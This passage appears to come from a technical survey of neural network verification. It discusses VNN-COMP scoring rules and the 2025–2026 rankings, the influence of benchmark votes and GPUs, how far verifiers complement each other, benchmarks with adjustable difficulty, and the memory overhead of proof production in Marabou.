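The time limits for all queries in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so benchmarks with many queries have short limits for each one. An ACAS Xu query has a limit of 116 seconds, although such queries took between seconds and days in the original study.

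Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, the organisers subtract a tool's start-up time from its running time. Another paragraph of the rules states that they used start-up time only to adjust the time limits and that it did not affect the scores. These descriptions are consistent because subtracting start-up time from the measured time has the same effect as extending the limit. Before 2025, faster tools also earned bonus points, so the correction could change a score directly. It can still determine whether a tool finishes within the limit. In 2025, for example, NNV took 14.2 seconds to start, and queries in the SAFENLP text benchmark had a limit of 20 seconds.

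A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Tools don't have to provide a proof for an UNSAT answer, though the organisers have a long-term goal of requiring one. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

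These rules have two side effects:

- Small benchmarks count as much as large ones. In 2026, CERSYVE had 12 queries and SAFENLP had 1,080, so one CERSYVE query was worth as much as 90 SAFENLP queries.
- A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. On CERSYVE, nnenum gave three correct answers and one wrong one, for a total of −120 points and a score of 0. More wrong answers would have cost it nothing further.

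Teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which left teams more than seven weeks to do so. To limit this tuning, VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers for a script that generates queries from a random seed, and in 2025 teams fixed their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. A team can therefore tune to a network but usually not to the exact images. ACAS Xu is an exception because its 45 networks and ten properties never change.

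### Results in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues report 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. These are the scores in the regular track, using the strict rule for counterexamples in 2025:

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
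|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | 0 |

α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 extended track with the full 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the α,β-CROWN team's fourth win in a row, so 2026 was its sixth.

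Ranking the tools by number of solved queries gives a slightly different order. Bright solved 2,048 queries in the regular track and NNV solved 1,991, but NNV finished two places higher. Bright supports only certain ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered all of the regular ones. Allowing a small numerical tolerance for counterexamples swaps NNV and nnenum in the 2025 ranking.

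### How benchmark votes and GPUs affect the ranking

The participating teams vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams support it, and otherwise goes to the extended track. Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their own tools can read.

The vote probably decided second place in 2025. NeuralSAT finished about 200 points ahead of PyRAT in the regular track. On the nine extended benchmarks, PyRAT scored 507 points and NeuralSAT 127, partly because NeuralSAT had signed up only for the regular track. Across both tracks, PyRAT scored 1,736 points and NeuralSAT 1,557.

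Seven of those nine benchmarks moved to the regular track in 2026, and PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT. The new benchmarks may explain one of the two places NeuralSAT lost that year, though PyRAT had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. The arrival of Vibecheck explains the other lost place.

The effect of that move is hard to separate from other changes. On CIFAR100, PyRAT solved 43% of the queries in 2025 and 59.5% in 2026, but α,β-CROWN's share also rose, from 64.5% to 80%, with the same kind of machine in both years. The 2026 queries may have been easier.

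The top eight tools in 2026 all used a GPU machine. The three tools that didn't use one came 9th, 11th and 12th, but two of them, SuperSimple and SobolBox, are simple by design.

Verifiers ranked differently in a test without GPUs than in the competition. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores. Their tests included two existing robustness benchmarks, with a limit of 360 seconds per query. On the digit classifiers of MNIST_FC, PyRAT solved 47 of 90 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 41. On the convolutional networks of oval21, Marabou solved 20 of 30, NeuralSAT solved 18 and α,β-CROWN solved 15. A user without a GPU could therefore choose badly by following the competition ranking.

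Measuring one query at a time also favours GPU tools. In a hypothetical example, a GPU tool takes 10 seconds per query and solves 360 in an hour. A CPU tool takes 300 seconds per query on one core, but it can run 64 queries at once on 64 cores and solve 768 in an hour. The organisers list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions.

### Whether one verifier dominates

The tool that wins a competition may still fail on queries that its rivals solve. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested how much verifiers differ in the queries they solve. The study covered eight complete verifiers, five for CPUs and three for GPUs, and 79 image classifiers from earlier research. It used 100 images per classifier and focused on changes of up to 0.012 per pixel. All tools ran with their default settings, as they would for a user without special expertise.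 The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

For ReLU networks without max-pooling, the study counted the queries that at least one tool solved and those that every tool solved:

| Tools and data | Queries | Solved by any | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five processor tools, handwritten digits | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five processor tools, CIFAR-10 photos | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
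| Three GPU tools, handwritten digits | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three GPU tools, CIFAR-10 photos | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak tool can bring the last column down to zero, so the wide gaps do not prove that the tools complement each other. König therefore also calculated each tool's marginal contribution, the number of queries that only that tool solves. Another measure, the Shapley value, divides the credit for each query equally among the tools that solve it.

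For example, suppose three tools all solve the same 80 queries. The first also solves 10 that no other tool solves, the second solves 5 such queries, and the third solves none. Their totals of 90, 85 and 80 look similar, but their marginal contributions are 10, 5 and 0, so a user who already has the first two tools would solve no more queries by adding the third. Their Shapley values are about 36.7, 31.7 and 26.7.

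König concluded that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. The same was true in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, each solved many queries that the other did not.

For networks with the tanh activation function, the ranking of the tools reversed between datasets. On handwritten digits, VeriNet, which runs on the CPU, solved 556 of 600 queries, while the two GPU tools that support tanh solved 319 between them. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved none and the GPU tools solved 497.

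Part of this conclusion no longer holds in later competitions. With the numerical tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,600 points in 2025, so no tool beat it on any regular benchmark. In 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, so all the other tools together could have added at most 209, or about 6%. The tools still complement each other somewhat. On one 2025 benchmark about camera movement, PyRAT correctly proved 95 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 94.

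However, the competition tests tuned tools, mostly with GPUs, on benchmarks the teams know in advance. König asked what a user can expect from default settings on a varied set of networks, which the competition does not measure.

### Benchmarks with adjustable difficulty

Existing benchmarks give only limited information about why a tool fails. Troxell and colleagues built queries that they can make harder in a chosen way while the correct answer stays UNSAT. One construction uses pairs of neurons with the inputs

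$$z_1 = \gamma + t, \qquad z_2 = \gamma - t$$

where $t$ depends on the network's input. Let $\gamma = 0.1$ and let $t$ range from −1 to 1. Each neuron's input then ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. But the two inputs always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more.

The network takes the larger output of each pair and uses the smallest of these results as the score of the correct class. All other classes score 0, and the correct class always scores at least 0.1 higher. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately allows both outputs in a pair to be 0, so it has to split. The designers can make the query harder by adding pairs or reducing $\gamma$.

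A second construction gives each wrong class a score that is a convex function of a few inputs. Such a function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. A verifier that does not use this fact must handle many unstable neurons. A third construction uses exact optimisation to place the edge of the input range just inside the decision boundary.

The table shows how many queries each tool solved on the server without a GPU, with a 600-second limit. A dash means the tool did not support the network.

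| Construction | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Near the boundary | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |

PyRAT leads on paired-neuron queries. NeuralSAT leads on queries near the boundary but solved fewer than half of the paired-neuron ones. The totals across all constructions therefore depend on how many queries of each kind the designers included.

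The ranking of the tools can also change within one construction. On the networks with tenth powers, both tools solved all three queries at a distance of 0.005 from the boundary, α,β-CROWN in about 8 to 10 seconds and NeuralSAT in about 38 to 44. At four distances between 0.002 and 0.0002, α,β-CROWN solved every query and NeuralSAT solved none. At 0.0001, both timed out. A benchmark that counts solved queries would show either a tie or a clear win for α,β-CROWN, depending on the distance. There was only one query at each of the smaller distances, so the exact distances at which the result changes are uncertain.

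Troxell and colleagues estimate five quantities for each query to describe difficulty in general: the smallest margin in a sample of inputs, the share of unstable neurons, the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$, the number of different linear functions the network follows within the input range, and the looseness of interval bounds relative to the smallest sampled margin. For example, if that margin is 0.1 and interval propagation gives a lower bound of −4.9, the relative gap is 5 / 0.1 = 50.

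This gap was at least 200,000 for 16 of the MNIST_FC queries, which suggests that loose bounds are the main obstacle for them. In oval21, at most two tools could solve each of seven queries, and all seven had an effective dimension above 1,000. These are correlations in a small experiment, but they suggest that tighter bounds would help with the first group and better handling of many relevant inputs would help with the second.

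### The small networks in proof studies

Isac and colleagues mostly study proof production on benchmarks that proof-producing Marabou can already handle. Three of the four benchmarks used to evaluate Picid also appear in VNN-COMP, where their networks are among the smallest. CERSYVE networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, SAFENLP networks about 4,000 and ACAS Xu networks about 13,000. The CIFAR100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and VGGNet16, the largest in the competition, has 138 million.

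This selection makes the measured overheads a poor guide to larger networks. The vectors that justify Marabou's current bounds show why, because the memory they need grows with the square of the number of ReLU neurons:

| ReLU neurons | Memory for the vectors |
|---|---|
| 300 | 9 MB |
| 10,000 | 9.6 GB |
| 100,000 | 960 GB |

Storing only nonzero entries could reduce these figures considerably, but the proof also needs memory. On the convolutional networks that Duong and colleagues tested, Marabou with its own checker completed almost no queries. An average over completed queries, such as the 5.7% overhead on ACAS Xu, does not measure the overhead of proofs for the queries Marabou fails to complete.
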